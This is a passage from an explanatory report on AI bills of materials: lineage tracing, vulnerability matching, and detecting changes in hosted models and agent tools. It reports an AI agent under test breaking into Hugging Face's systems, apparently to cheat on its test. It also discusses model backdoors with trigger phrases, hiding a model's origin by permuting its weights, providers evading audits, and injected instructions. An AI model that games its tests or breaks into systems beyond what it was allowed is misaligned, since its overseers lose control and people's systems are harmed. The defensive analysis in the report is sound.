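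Better software would not recover everything, since 194 of the 312 cards in ALOHA's sample had no information about datasets under any heading. Some publishers keep this information secret for commercial reasons, and others may not have bothered to include it.

Publishers could fix the misplaced information with little effort by using the template, but they may not be very interested. In *Are AIBOMs Welcome?*, Nocera, Romano and colleagues report limited engagement from the Hugging Face community and mixed views of AIBOMs.

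### Evidence in linked documents

Some of the missing information is in research papers or dataset pages that the model card links to. In *ES-Trace*, Xu, Wang and Tan (2026) measured how much more information readers find by following those links. They audited 26 models that can write code, from 10 publishers, by searching 77 documents for evidence on 20 subjects related to ethical sourcing, including consent, licensing, workers' pay and emissions.

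For each document and subject, a language model answered five yes-or-no questions. The easiest was whether the document mentions the subject, and the hardest was whether it provides something a reader can verify, such as a link or a figure. The score was the number of yes answers before the first no, so it ran from 0 to 5. In a check on 230 document-subject pairs, the model gave the same score as human readers in about 76% of cases, with the sample weighted to represent all the documents.

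The model cards alone scored 1.77 on average. Adding the documents they link to raised the average to 2.82 and reduced the share of cases with no evidence from 55% to 34%. Most of the improvement came from links in the structured metadata, which a generator could follow automatically. The OWASP tool doesn't follow them. Its record for one version of OLMo 2, an open language model, links to the technical paper but lists energy consumption as missing, although the paper gives a figure of 131 megawatt-hours for the initial training.

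These are questions about ethics, so the scores don't measure how well the documents would help a security team. But the same problem would affect any fact that a publisher put in a paper and left off the card.

Following links also creates a new way to be wrong, because the linked document may describe something else. Xu and colleagues found several such cases:

- The card for StarCoder2-15B links to a paper with emissions figures for the two smaller StarCoder2 models but not for this one.
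- The cards for two older Qwen models link to code repositories that their owners have since renamed and that now describe Qwen3.
- A metadata link on DeepSeek-Coder-V2's page leads to the paper for an earlier method, not to the model's own report.
- The card for Code Llama 34B gives 65.3 tonnes of emissions for training nine models, while the updated paper gives 228.55 tonnes for 12.

Removing or correcting such cases changed the average scores very little, but a buyer wants to know about one particular model. If a generator had copied the StarCoder2 figures into the record for the 15-billion-parameter model, the field would have been filled in and linked to a genuine source, but the figures would have been false. Xu and colleagues recommend that an AIBOM specify which model and version each linked document describes.

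### Gaps in the links between models

If a record omits the link to a parent model or dataset, readers can't use it to trace anything further up the chain, whereas a missing description affects only that record. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker (2025) set out to map how models depend on one another, which researchers had studied less than the links between models and software. Stalnaker and colleagues analysed 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets, according to the later paper *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), which covers roughly twice as many of each and adds the software that uses the models.

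Both projects depend on what publishers declare. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) notes that Stalnaker and colleagues built their map from declared metadata alone, so it can show only part of the real supply chain. The same paper reports that 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data in metadata. The figure in the Alabama study is much higher, at 39%, probably in large part because Erfan and colleagues left out models with few downloads, which make up 29 in every 30.

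Gaps in records also accumulate along a supply chain. Xu and colleagues cite work by Jewitt and colleagues, who traced 232,270 routes from a dataset through a model to an application and found that 62.3% included at least one component with no declared licence. Licences are among the better-documented fields, so the share of routes with undocumented training data could well be higher.

Even a declared dataset may not be the one a buyer needs to know about. Nine of the 26 models in the ES-Trace audit declare datasets. Six of the nine were further trained to follow instructions, and five of those six list only the data for that later stage, not the much larger collection used to train the base model. Following the declared parent links for one to three steps led to the original training data for four of the five. The fifth, a Granite model from IBM, is listed as its own parent.

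### Inferring a parent from weights or behaviour

If a model's page names no parent, someone who has the model's weights can look for one. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly. Models trained separately from scratch normally end up with unrelated weights, even if they share a design and training data, because they start from different random numbers.

One simple test writes the corresponding weights of two models as lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculates their cosine similarity:

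similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the numbers pairwise and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the list treated as a vector. The answer is close to 1 if the lists have nearly the same pattern and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Take three invented weights from each of three models:

```
Model A:   0.80   -0.50    0.30
Model B:   0.79   -0.52    0.31     similarity to A:   0.9997
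Model C:   0.40    0.60   -0.10     similarity to A:  -0.01
```

B looks like a fine-tuned copy of A, and C does not. With only three numbers, the resemblance could be a coincidence, but real models have billions. Compression rarely hides the relationship, because rounding changes each weight only a little.

Other changes can defeat the test. Someone who wanted to conceal a model's origin could reorder its internal units and adjust the next layer to match, which would leave the model's answers unchanged. A position-by-position comparison would then find no similarity unless the investigator first worked out which units correspond. A distilled model shares no weights with the model it was distilled from, and may have a different design. A merged model can resemble several parents. Two models fine-tuned from the same base will resemble each other although neither is the other's parent. Similarity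 is also the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first.

If the weights of one model are unavailable, an investigator can give both models the same prompts and compare the answers. The comparison needs a baseline of unrelated models, because most competent models agree on easy questions. Unrelated models may also agree because they were trained on much of the same text. Heavy fine-tuning can make a model answer quite differently from the one it was derived from.

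Either method becomes less reliable when the investigator has no particular parent model in mind. A test that wrongly links two unrelated models once in 1,000 comparisons would produce about 98 false parents if it compared one model with all 97,940 in the Alabama study. An inferred parent therefore needs further checking. An AIBOM that includes one should label it as inferred and name the method, so that a buyer doesn't mistake it for a declaration by the publisher.

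## How a buyer uses the record, and the evidence that it lowers risk

A buyer can use an AIBOM to reject a bad component before purchase, notice that a file has changed, or find the affected systems after a warning. If enough buyers do this, suppliers also have a reason to choose better components. Each of these could plausibly lower cyber risk, but each needs things that aren't in the record, and nobody seems to have measured how much harm any of them prevents.

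### What each use needs besides the record

The insurer in the invented example could ask Fenwick Software for the claims assistant's record before signing the contract. It might then refuse any product that loads pickle files, or any model from a hub account that it can't identify. To do so, it would need written rules, another product to buy instead, and somebody with the authority to refuse a tool that the claims department already likes. Screening catches only problems that the record shows or that someone has already reported.

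To catch an altered file, the insurer needs a program that hashes the files before loading them, a signed record to compare the hashes with, and a plan for handling mismatches. Most mismatches will probably be innocent, for example because Fenwick shipped an update and forgot to send a new record. Staff who see enough of these may start approving mismatched files without investigating.

Finding affected systems has the most requirements. Somebody has to issue a warning that identifies the component the same way the record does. The insurer needs a list of where each product is running, because the AIBOM describes version 3.2 of the assistant but doesn't show which of the insurer's servers run it. The insurer also needs staff who understand the result and have permission to switch a system off.

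Friedman and Leiserson think that organisations may have to respond to information about how trustworthy particular companies or people are, as well as to reports of vulnerabilities. They mention a software attack traced to one open-source contributor, who is still anonymous. An insurer could act on a warning about a company or person only if its records name whoever made or supplied each component.

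Pressure on suppliers works slowly. Suppose Fenwick loses two contracts because it can't tell customers what data model A was trained on. If it finds out why it lost, and other buyers ask the same question, it may switch to a base model with published training data. It might also switch to a model that is easier to document but not necessarily safer. Friedman and Leiserson expect vendors with good machine-readable data to answer customers' questions more cheaply. That would give those vendors a commercial advantage even if few customers read a whole record.

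### A warning about model A

Suppose that researchers discover a backdoor in version 2.0 of base model A. When a certain phrase appears in a claim, the model recommends paying it. The researchers publish the model's name, its hash (41c9...e07a) and the phrase. The insurer's response could go like this:

1. Its software searches all its AIBOMs for the hash and finds model A in the record for Claims Assistant 3.2.
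2. The software follows the "Derived from" link from A to model B, and the "Includes" link from B to the assistant.
3. The security team looks up which servers run version 3.2. It hashes the model files there and compares the result with B's hash in the record, to confirm that the servers hold the model that the record describes.
4. A manager decides what to do in the meantime. The insurer could switch the assistant off or have a person check every payment it recommends.
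5. Fenwick gives model B some test claims with and without the phrase, to see whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning.
6. If it did, Fenwick fine-tunes a different base model and sends a new version with a new record, which the insurer checks before installing.

The AIBOM provides most of what the insurer needs for the first two steps and the hash for the third. Without it, the insurer would have to write to Fenwick and wait for an answer. This saves little time for one product, but it could save a lot for an insurer with several hundred, most of them from vendors who have never heard of model A.

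Deciding what to do, testing the model and replacing it could take weeks, with or without a record. It would take longer if the researchers had found signs of a backdoor but not the phrase that triggers it. Fenwick would then have no reliable test, and the insurer would have to either use a tool that may be dangerous or go without one.

### How many affected systems a search finds

In another invented example, a firm has 12 systems that contain model A or a model derived from it. A search for A by name finds 5 of them, or 42%, because the other 7 contain derivatives with different names. When the firm also follows the lineage in its records, it finds 9, or 75%. Nobody recorded the parent of the models in the remaining three, so the firm will probably keep running them and believe it has dealt with the problem.

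The firm can't calculate the 75% itself, because it doesn't know the total is 12. But it can list every system whose lineage is recorded as unknown and check those by hand. The three missing systems will be on that list only if their lineage was recorded as unknown rather than left blank.

Long chains make this worse. Suppose that someone fine-tunes A to make B, a volunteer compresses B, and a vendor builds the compressed copy into a product. A search can lead from A to the product only if somebody recorded all three links. If each link is recorded with probability *p*, independently of the others, then for a chain of *n* links

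probability that the chain is traceable = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.8 and three links, this is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the firm could trace only about half of such chains.

| Links in the chain | Traceable if each link is recorded with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 33% |

A buyer could trace 90% of three-link chains only if each link were recorded about 97% of the time. Real records may fall far short of this, since only 39% of the generated records in the University of Alabama's study named a dataset.

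Gaps are unlikely to be independent. A publisher who leaves out one fact may well leave out others, so the gaps could cluster in some chains. If 80% of the links are recorded at each of three steps, between 40% and 80% of chains can be traced. The share is 80% if all the gaps fall in the same chains, and 40% if no chain has more than one gap.

Chains also share links, so if Fenwick forgets to record that B came from A, every customer who relies on Fenwick's record loses that connection. A single correction from Fenwick would restore it for all of them.

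For a warning to travel down the chain without a search, each supplier would have to know who its customers are and tell them. Northfield Laboratory, which made A, doesn't know who downloaded it from the hub. The developers of Log4j had the same problem, with no customer list to show who used their library.

### Why warnings and records fail to match

A vulnerability scanner for ordinary software takes the names and versions of components from an SBOM and looks them up in databases such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that gives each known flaw a number. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes tools that automate this lookup.

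Matching components to known vulnerabilities often fails even for software. According to *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026), most components in automatically generated SBOMs have no match in CVE or in national vulnerability databases. Some of these components may have no known flaws, while others may be listed under a slightly different name, and a scan that finds no match doesn't show which is the case. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) lists aligning SBOMs with vulnerability databases as a task for future research.

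The identifiers in these databases are designed for components that have a maker, a name and a series of versions. If the developers of library L release version 4.1.3 to fix a flaw, they can warn users about "all versions before 4.1.3". A model's derivatives don't form a single series. Model A may have hundreds of them by different people, each with its own name and numbering, so whoever writes the warning can't list them all. Further training may also have removed the flaw from some of them.

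A hash avoids confusion over names, but it matches only exact copies. For modified models, a buyer still has to trace the lineage, which has gaps.

The insurer also has less to match the record against. A flaw in a program that loads or runs models can go into CVE like any other software flaw, but no comparable catalogue of poisoned datasets and backdoors in weights seems to be in wide use. ATLAS, a catalogue from the US research organisation MITRE, covers attacks on AI. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a list of threats to test for, such as poisoned training data and hidden triggers. However, ATLAS mainly classifies attack methods, so the insurer couldn't use it to look up which models have known backdoors.

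Buyers may instead learn of a bad model from a research paper or a company's blog post. Someone at each buyer then has to read it, work out which model it concerns and type in a search. Friedman and Leiserson say that any duty to respond to new risks would have to specify which risks count and where organisations can find out about them.

A useful warning about a model would probably need more than a CVE entry normally contains. The insurer would want the model's hash, the other names people have uploaded it under, and a test that the insurer or Fenwick could run on derivatives. If poisoned data caused the problem, the insurer would also want the dataset's hash, because developers may have trained other models on the same copy.

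### Evidence from ordinary software

Advocates of SBOMs often cite Log4Shell. The official US review of the incident, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), drew on information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. The board spoke to groups representing organisations already using SBOMs, and none reported having used them to find Log4j. The board thought that SBOMs suffered from inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation on the receiving side.

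This is only weak evidence against SBOMs. NTIA published its first list of minimum elements just five months before Log4Shell became public, so most organisations can't have had many SBOMs to search. The board itself recommended better SBOM tools. Still, Log4Shell is an example of the problem SBOMs are supposed to solve, and shouldn't be counted as a case in which they solved it.

The board found that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j. They also had technical resources, established procedures and the ability to mobilise the whole organisation, so it is hard to tell how much this knowledge helped on its own. Other organisations struggled, and one US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response, roughly 19 people working for a year. An SBOM might have shortened the search for affected systems, but the department would still have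 had to update them.

More recently, Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025) tested vulnerability scanners on accurate SBOMs. In *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, they studied 2,414 open-source projects in four programming languages. They generated accurate, consistent SBOMs from lock files, which record the exact version of every dependency a package manager installed. They then ran scanners on the SBOMs and checked a set of the reported vulnerabilities by hand. Of those they checked, 92.0% were false alarms.

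In most of these cases the scanner correctly reported that the project contained a vulnerable version of a library, but the project never used the part with the flaw. Some security teams would want to update anyway, since a later change to the project could bring the flawed code into use. But a team that gets a dozen alerts for every real problem tends to stop reading them, which Zhou and colleagues call alert fatigue.

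One study found that analysing which functions a program actually calls could remove 61.9% of false alerts. If 8 of 100 alerts were genuine and 92 false, the analysis would remove about 57 of the false ones and leave 35. Even if it never removed a genuine alert, about four in five of the remaining alerts would be false. The analysis is also difficult to automate fully, because the main vulnerability databases often don't specify which functions contain the flaw.

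Suppliers can help by issuing a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a given vulnerability affects their product. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* repeats an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in an SBOM's components aren't exploitable in the finished product. If that is right, suppliers could rule out most of them. Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only communicates an analysis that the supplier still has to do.

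It is unclear whether AIBOMs would produce as many false alarms. Fenwick could issue the equivalent of a VEX statement for model B if its tests showed that the backdoor hadn't survived. It would be much riskier to dismiss a backdoor on the grounds that nobody will trigger it, because anyone who can file a claim can include the trigger phrase in the text they send to the claims assistant. An outsider would find it harder to trigger a backdoor in a model that processes only the insurer's own accounts.

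None of this research measures whether buyers are safer. There seems to be no published study showing that organisations with SBOMs or AIBOMs have fewer incidents, or measuring how much faster they respond than organisations without them. Surveys don't measure these outcomes either. *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) mentions an industry report that put "SBOM readiness" at 90%, but that figure describes how prepared organisations were to produce and use SBOMs.

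It would be difficult to test whether SBOMs lower risk by studying real incidents. Organisations with good SBOMs probably have better security teams too, so they might respond faster even without the SBOMs. Counting attacks is also hard. The Cyber Safety Review Board could find no authoritative source on how often attackers had exploited Log4j, partly because many organisations don't collect that information.

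An easier test would be an exercise in which researchers give two groups of security staff the same set of AI systems, but give AIBOMs to only one group, and then issue a mock warning about a base model. They could measure how long each group takes to find the affected systems and how many it misses. This would test the claim about speed, which advocates make most often, but it wouldn't show that AIBOMs prevent attacks.

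### A pilot that added test results to the record

The most informative trial of an AIBOM so far may be the one by Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. They began by designing an AIBOM with ten categories of information, from training data to ethical considerations. They found that a complete record wasn't enough to understand a model's security, that many entries depended on publisher claims that nobody could verify, and that filling in the records by hand would be unsustainable for large numbers of models.

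Nathanson and colleagues then tried the AIBOM on the laboratory's internal platform for language models, and filled one in for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many of the questions required information that was unpublished or unverified. Some were for the model's developer, who controls the training data, and others were for the organisation running the model, which controls the servers, so they recommended a separate set of questions for each. They also wanted each question to include the reason for asking it, an example of a good answer, and the action a reviewer should take.

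They then largely gave up on description and built a framework called AI Risk Scanning (AIRS). It has 41 fields in five categories, and many of the fields contain the results of automated tests. An ordinary AIBOM might state that a model is in a safe file format, while an AIRS record would also contain the log of a program that tried to load the model.

The researchers demonstrated AIRS on a compressed version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The software accepted the genuine weights, blocked a file in an unsafe format, and rejected a weights file in which they had changed a single byte. These results show that the software works, but the researchers ran only one test of each kind, and it would have been surprising if either bad file had got through.

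A harder test checked for contamination, meaning texts that had improperly ended up in a model's training data. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they were trained on, so the test measured the probability the model assigned to each text. Nathanson and colleagues report the results as an AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test scored 0.646 on contaminated material and 0.512 in a control run.

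They also set the threshold so that 5% of clean texts would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the test detected 50% of the contaminated cases, but the detection rate in the control run was 26.7%, when guessing should give about 5%. The sample size was 30, so chance could account for much of that gap. Nathanson and colleagues call the tests informative but not definitive, and recommend using them to decide what to examine further, not whether to accept a model.

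AIRS would help most with screening and detecting altered files, because the insurer could repeat many of the tests itself instead of trusting Fenwick. It would help less after a warning, since a test for one backdoor reveals little about another. The framework covers only the files of text-based language models, not the tools, databases and agents around them. The pilots covered very few models and did not measure incidents or response times, so they can't show whether a buyer with an AIRS record is safer.

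### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to cheat on the test, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). In August, Dana Simberkoff, an executive at the software vendor AvePoint, argued in an SC Media commentary (2026) that the incident showed the need for wider use of AIBOMs, which she said would speed up responses to such incidents.

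Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, gives little support for this. The company had found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or apps on the site, and it had verified that its published packages and container images were clean. The agent had gained access to some internal datasets and to several credentials that Hugging Face's services used. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Here is what an AIBOM could have told a customer who read the disclosure that day:

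| Customer's question | Answer from an AIBOM |
|---|---|
| Which of our products contain files from Hugging Face? | A list, if the record names the supplier of each model and dataset |
| Has anyone altered our copies? | Yes or no, if the record has hashes from before the intrusion |
| Did the agent read our private data? | None |
| Did the agent get hold of our access tokens? | None |

The first two answers have some value. A customer could have checked its files without relying on Hugging Face's word, and if the company had later discovered an altered model, customers with good records could have found it quickly. But as far as anyone knows, no model was altered. The important questions were about data and credentials, and only Hugging Face's investigation could answer them.

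An AIBOM wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much either. The agent got in through a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset-processing software. The dataset came from outside, so no one would have listed it as a component in advance. Hugging Face detected the intrusion from unusual activity and reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events. A list of Hugging Face's components couldn't have identified the attacker's model either. The company didn't know which model it was until after the disclosure, and OpenAI (2026) announced the connection to its own models on 21 July.

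Simberkoff proposes a wider record than most people who propose AIBOMs, one that would include identities, permissions, the owners of each system and the data that an agent can reach. With that record, a customer could have found which of its systems held a Hugging Face token and replaced all the tokens faster. But the customer would have to compile most of it, because a vendor like Fenwick doesn't know what permissions the insurer has granted. The record would be closer to an inventory of the customer's own systems than to a supplier's list of components.

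The breach is therefore a poor argument for AIBOMs as most proposals define them. The LiteLLM attacks of the same year are a better argument because companies urgently needed to know whether they had installed particular versions of a package, though an ordinary SBOM would also have provided that information.

### Whether records help attackers

A list of components might help an attacker as much as a defender. If the insurer published the record for its claims assistant, someone who knew about a backdoor in model A would learn that the assistant contained a descendant of that model. Someone who wanted to attack the insurer would also learn that Harrow supplies the training data, and could try to bribe an employee there.

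For ordinary software the objection is fairly weak, because attackers manage well without such lists. After the disclosure of Log4Shell, many organisations reported widespread scanning of their systems, and Israel's national cyber directorate alone observed about 3 million attempts to exploit the flaw. Trying every system in reach takes almost no effort, so attackers have little need to find out first which ones are vulnerable. They can also learn about flaws from the fixes. The Cyber Safety Review Board mentions a 2022 case in which attackers reverse-engineered updates from the software company VMware within 48 hours of release.

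The objection is stronger for AI because an outsider can't easily tell which base model a product uses, especially after fine-tuning. Trying a trigger phrase on every AI product would be slower than scanning for Log4j, and many products are open only to a company's own staff. A public AIBOM would save an attacker that work. But a defender who has just read about a backdoor needs the same information as the attacker who planted it, and without a record, only the attacker may have the time and motivation to find it.

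Much of this depends on who receives the record. Fenwick could give it to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and their security teams could search it as well as they could search a public one. Warnings can also be private. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* describes SENTINEL, a system that can send encrypted advisories to selected recipients so that attackers don't learn of a flaw before customers can fix it.

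A supplier can also answer questions without handing over the record. Friedman and Leiserson give the example of a European company that wants to avoid AI built on data collected outside a data-protection regime. It could ask for an attestation or an outside assessment instead of full details of the sources. Friedman and Leiserson accept that this is a compromise, because they want users to have the information themselves rather than ask each vendor whenever a new threat appears. A customer who has to ask also relies on the supplier to answer quickly and truthfully, and might be one of thousands asking the same question on the same day.

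## Hosted models and agents that change after the record is written

An AIBOM describes an AI system as it was when the author last updated the record. For a downloaded model, the record can stay accurate for years, because the files don't change until somebody replaces them. But suppose Fenwick Software redesigns its claims assistant to send each claim to a model on Northfield Laboratory's servers, look up similar claims in a database, and use outside tools to check repair prices and email garages. Fenwick gives the insurer an accurate record in November. By January, Northfield has retrained the model without renaming it, the database has 4,000 more claims, and the assistant has started using a pricing tool that didn't exist in November. The signature on the record is still valid even though its description of the system is out of date.

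The database alone could cause this. Each new claim changes the database's hash, so the record can identify the collection and who may add to it, but not its future contents. An attacker could submit a claim containing hidden instructions for the model. Friedman and Leiserson say that an AIBOM can't fully capture a system's state at a particular moment, partly because of retrieval and tool use.

### How often hosted models change

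In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked for changes at 189 endpoints (the addresses where programs send requests to a model) from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. These values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's usual range.

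The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, so a company that used ten such endpoints could expect eight or nine a year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. When the researchers asked about some earlier suspected changes, two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. Some changes may have involved new hardware or software rather than new weights, and most were probably harmless.

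In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that a provider puts before the user's text. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An AIBOM that identified these models by name and version would probably not have changed during any of these incidents.

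### What can stand in for the hash

The insurer can't hash weights it never receives. It could ask Fenwick to use a pinned version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a name that is supposed to refer to one fixed release. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in that endpoint between June and December 2025. But a pinned name doesn't guarantee a fixed model. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a subtler problem, in which a provider changes the configuration behind a pinned name and still considers it the same model.

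Together AI announced the redirect in its public changelog, so a customer who read it would have known. Change notices demand little of the buyer, and a contract can require them, but they cover only what the provider knows about and considers a change.

Northfield could also sign a dated attestation that the endpoint serves weights with a particular hash, though the insurer couldn't check the claim. A cryptographic proof that an answer came from a particular model would be stronger evidence. One method, zkLLM, takes several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Another, TOPLOC, is much faster but still needs the provider's cooperation.

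### Testing which model answers

Statistical tests don't need cooperation. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed one to catch a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The difficulty is that honest providers also get different text out of the same model, because they choose different settings. One of these is the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The test works like this:

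1. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts and runs the advertised model on its own computer to work out how surprising that model finds each answer. A token to which the model gives probability *p* has a surprisal of −log *p*. Each answer's score is

   *z* = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) ÷ standard deviation

2. The tester looks for the temperature at which the 200 scores add up to roughly zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which tend to shift all the answers together.
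3. The tester counts the answers that still score above 3. These are answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. If there are too many, the endpoint fails.

The researchers set the maximum acceptable count by running the genuine models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and choosing a limit that kept false alarms to about 5% in each. For short answers from one model, the limit was 7 out of 200.

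The researchers collected 143,955 responses. They measured false alarms on 26 honest endpoints serving two open models. To measure detection, they mixed answers from substitute models into genuine ones, so they haven't shown that the test catches a real case of cheating. The table gives the results for the main substitute model when it answered 10% of the requests.

| Advertised model and length of answers | Highest false-alarm rate | Chance of detection |
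|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 30 tokens | 3.5% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, up to 400 tokens | 0.2% | 69% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 30 tokens | 0.3% | 89% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, up to 400 tokens | 6.9% | 100% |

Across all 16 combinations of substitute, advertised model and answer length, the median chance of detection was 99%. The test almost always failed in only one combination, where the substitute was the previous Qwen release, served from the developer's own platform with long answers. It detected that substitution at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted. This is a serious gap because an older release of the same model is a fairly obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money.

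An audit takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor and costs less than $0.16 in fees, so an insurer could afford one every week. At the worst false-alarm rate in the table, weekly audits would produce three or four false alarms a year, though most honest endpoints had far lower rates. A failed audit doesn't prove substitution. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Conversely, endpoints serving weights compressed to four bits almost always passed with short answers, although a hash comparison would have rejected those files.

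The method requires the advertised model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for these models, called B3IT, that detects only whether a model has changed. At temperature zero, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. On some prompts two tokens are almost tied, so the first token varies, and a tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The tester finds five such prompts, samples each 50 times, and later samples each three more times to see whether the variation has disappeared. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model will give the same token all three times on about a quarter of the prompts, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks.

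B3IT scored an AUC of 0.9 on deliberately altered copies of open models (guessing gives 0.5), and hourly checks would cost an estimated $2.20 a year. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's redirect, which the changelog confirmed. They found suitable prompts on only 78% of the endpoints they searched. The method also doesn't show what changed, and it would not detect a provider that served the wrong model from the start. According to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), the tester may also need new prompts after each change, which that paper's own method avoids by using a fixed set.

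A dishonest provider could defeat some of these tests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could recognise specially constructed prompts and send them to the genuine model. B3IT's one-token prompts would be easier to recognise than the ordinary conversations that Mei and colleagues use.

### Tools that change behind the same name

An agent is an AI system that chooses and uses tools to carry out a task. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that sends email, and describes them in text that the model reads. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools in which those that change something in the world, rather than look things up, rose from 27% to 65% of usage.

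Fenwick could list its MCP servers and their versions, but the list might not show changes to the servers' tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the MCP registry. The registry tracks changes to a server's description, package and address, but not to the definitions of its tools. A tool that only reads files could gain the ability to delete them without any change to the registry entry.

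Tools seem to change much more often than server descriptions. A study of 19,099 servers, summarised in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), found that only 8.6% had their descriptions rewritten over about 89 days. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. The samples and periods differ, but an unchanged description is poor evidence that the tools are unchanged. *MCPEvol-Bench* also found that the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks, so a record can also come to list many servers that no longer work.

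A tool's behaviour can also change while its server's version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) describes a check that repeats requests to tools and compares the answers. Over 77 days, seven tools gave different answers, though the recorded version of every server stayed the same. At least one of these tools reports current conditions, so its answers should change, and a tester would need to know this to interpret the result. In a simulation where servers changed their behaviour after approval, the check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

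### What a record for agents could contain

Proposals for agent records range from simple inventories to permissions that software enforces. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) outlines an Agent Bill of Materials, and *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) has a narrower record for tool servers. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, focus on what an agent is allowed to do and leave ordinary components to the SBOM and AIBOM. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) describes AI agents that update the record while the software runs. *AgentBound* (2025) proposes that a program enforce a list of permissions for each MCP server.

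| Proposal | What it records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Bill of Materials | Weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, initial memory, MCP servers and their permissions | Not settled; it is a concept without a prototype |
| *MCP Pitfall Lab* | Each tool's name, description, inputs, risky inputs and approval steps | When someone reviews the server |
| Dutta and Moharir | Tools, permissions, credentials, memory, autonomy, approval steps and logging | Before deployment and at each new version |
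| *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* | The software environment, changes in dependencies and the decisions of the agents that keep the record | While the software runs |
| *AgentBound* | The files, network addresses and other resources a server may use | In advance, with details filled in at each run |

Dutta and Moharir tested their format on 13 open-source agents. They made 33 changes to the agents' records, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and their software identified all 33. This shows only that the software can compare two versions of a record. The software would miss a new tool that nobody declared, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the format depends on accurate declarations. They also scored how well investigators could reconstruct an incident from each agent's logs and other evidence. Coding agents, the highest-scoring group, averaged only 34.6 out of 100.

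The Coalition for Secure AI has worked on identity and access for agents, and on MCP security. Friedman and Leiserson cite this work to illustrate how a system can create an agent for one task, delegate authority to it and shut it down afterwards. A nightly inventory might never list such an agent, so the insurer would need a log of who authorised it and what it did.

Dutta and Moharir's format has a field for an agent's level of autonomy. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including autonomy in its list but left it out, although it thought autonomy might become more relevant as agents develop. If the insurer were warned that a model had a backdoor, it would want to switch off an assistant that pays claims by itself before one that only drafts summaries, but a record that follows the G7 list needn't show which assistants act by themselves. An autonomy field could also go out of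 date, since an administrator might remove an approval step by changing one setting.

### Regenerating the record or monitoring the system

Fenwick could try to keep up by issuing new records often. In her SC Media commentary, Simberkoff argues for a "living" inventory that organisations refresh at deployment and at every major change. Generating a file takes little computing, but the main burden is the time people spend reviewing the differences, many of which may be trivial.

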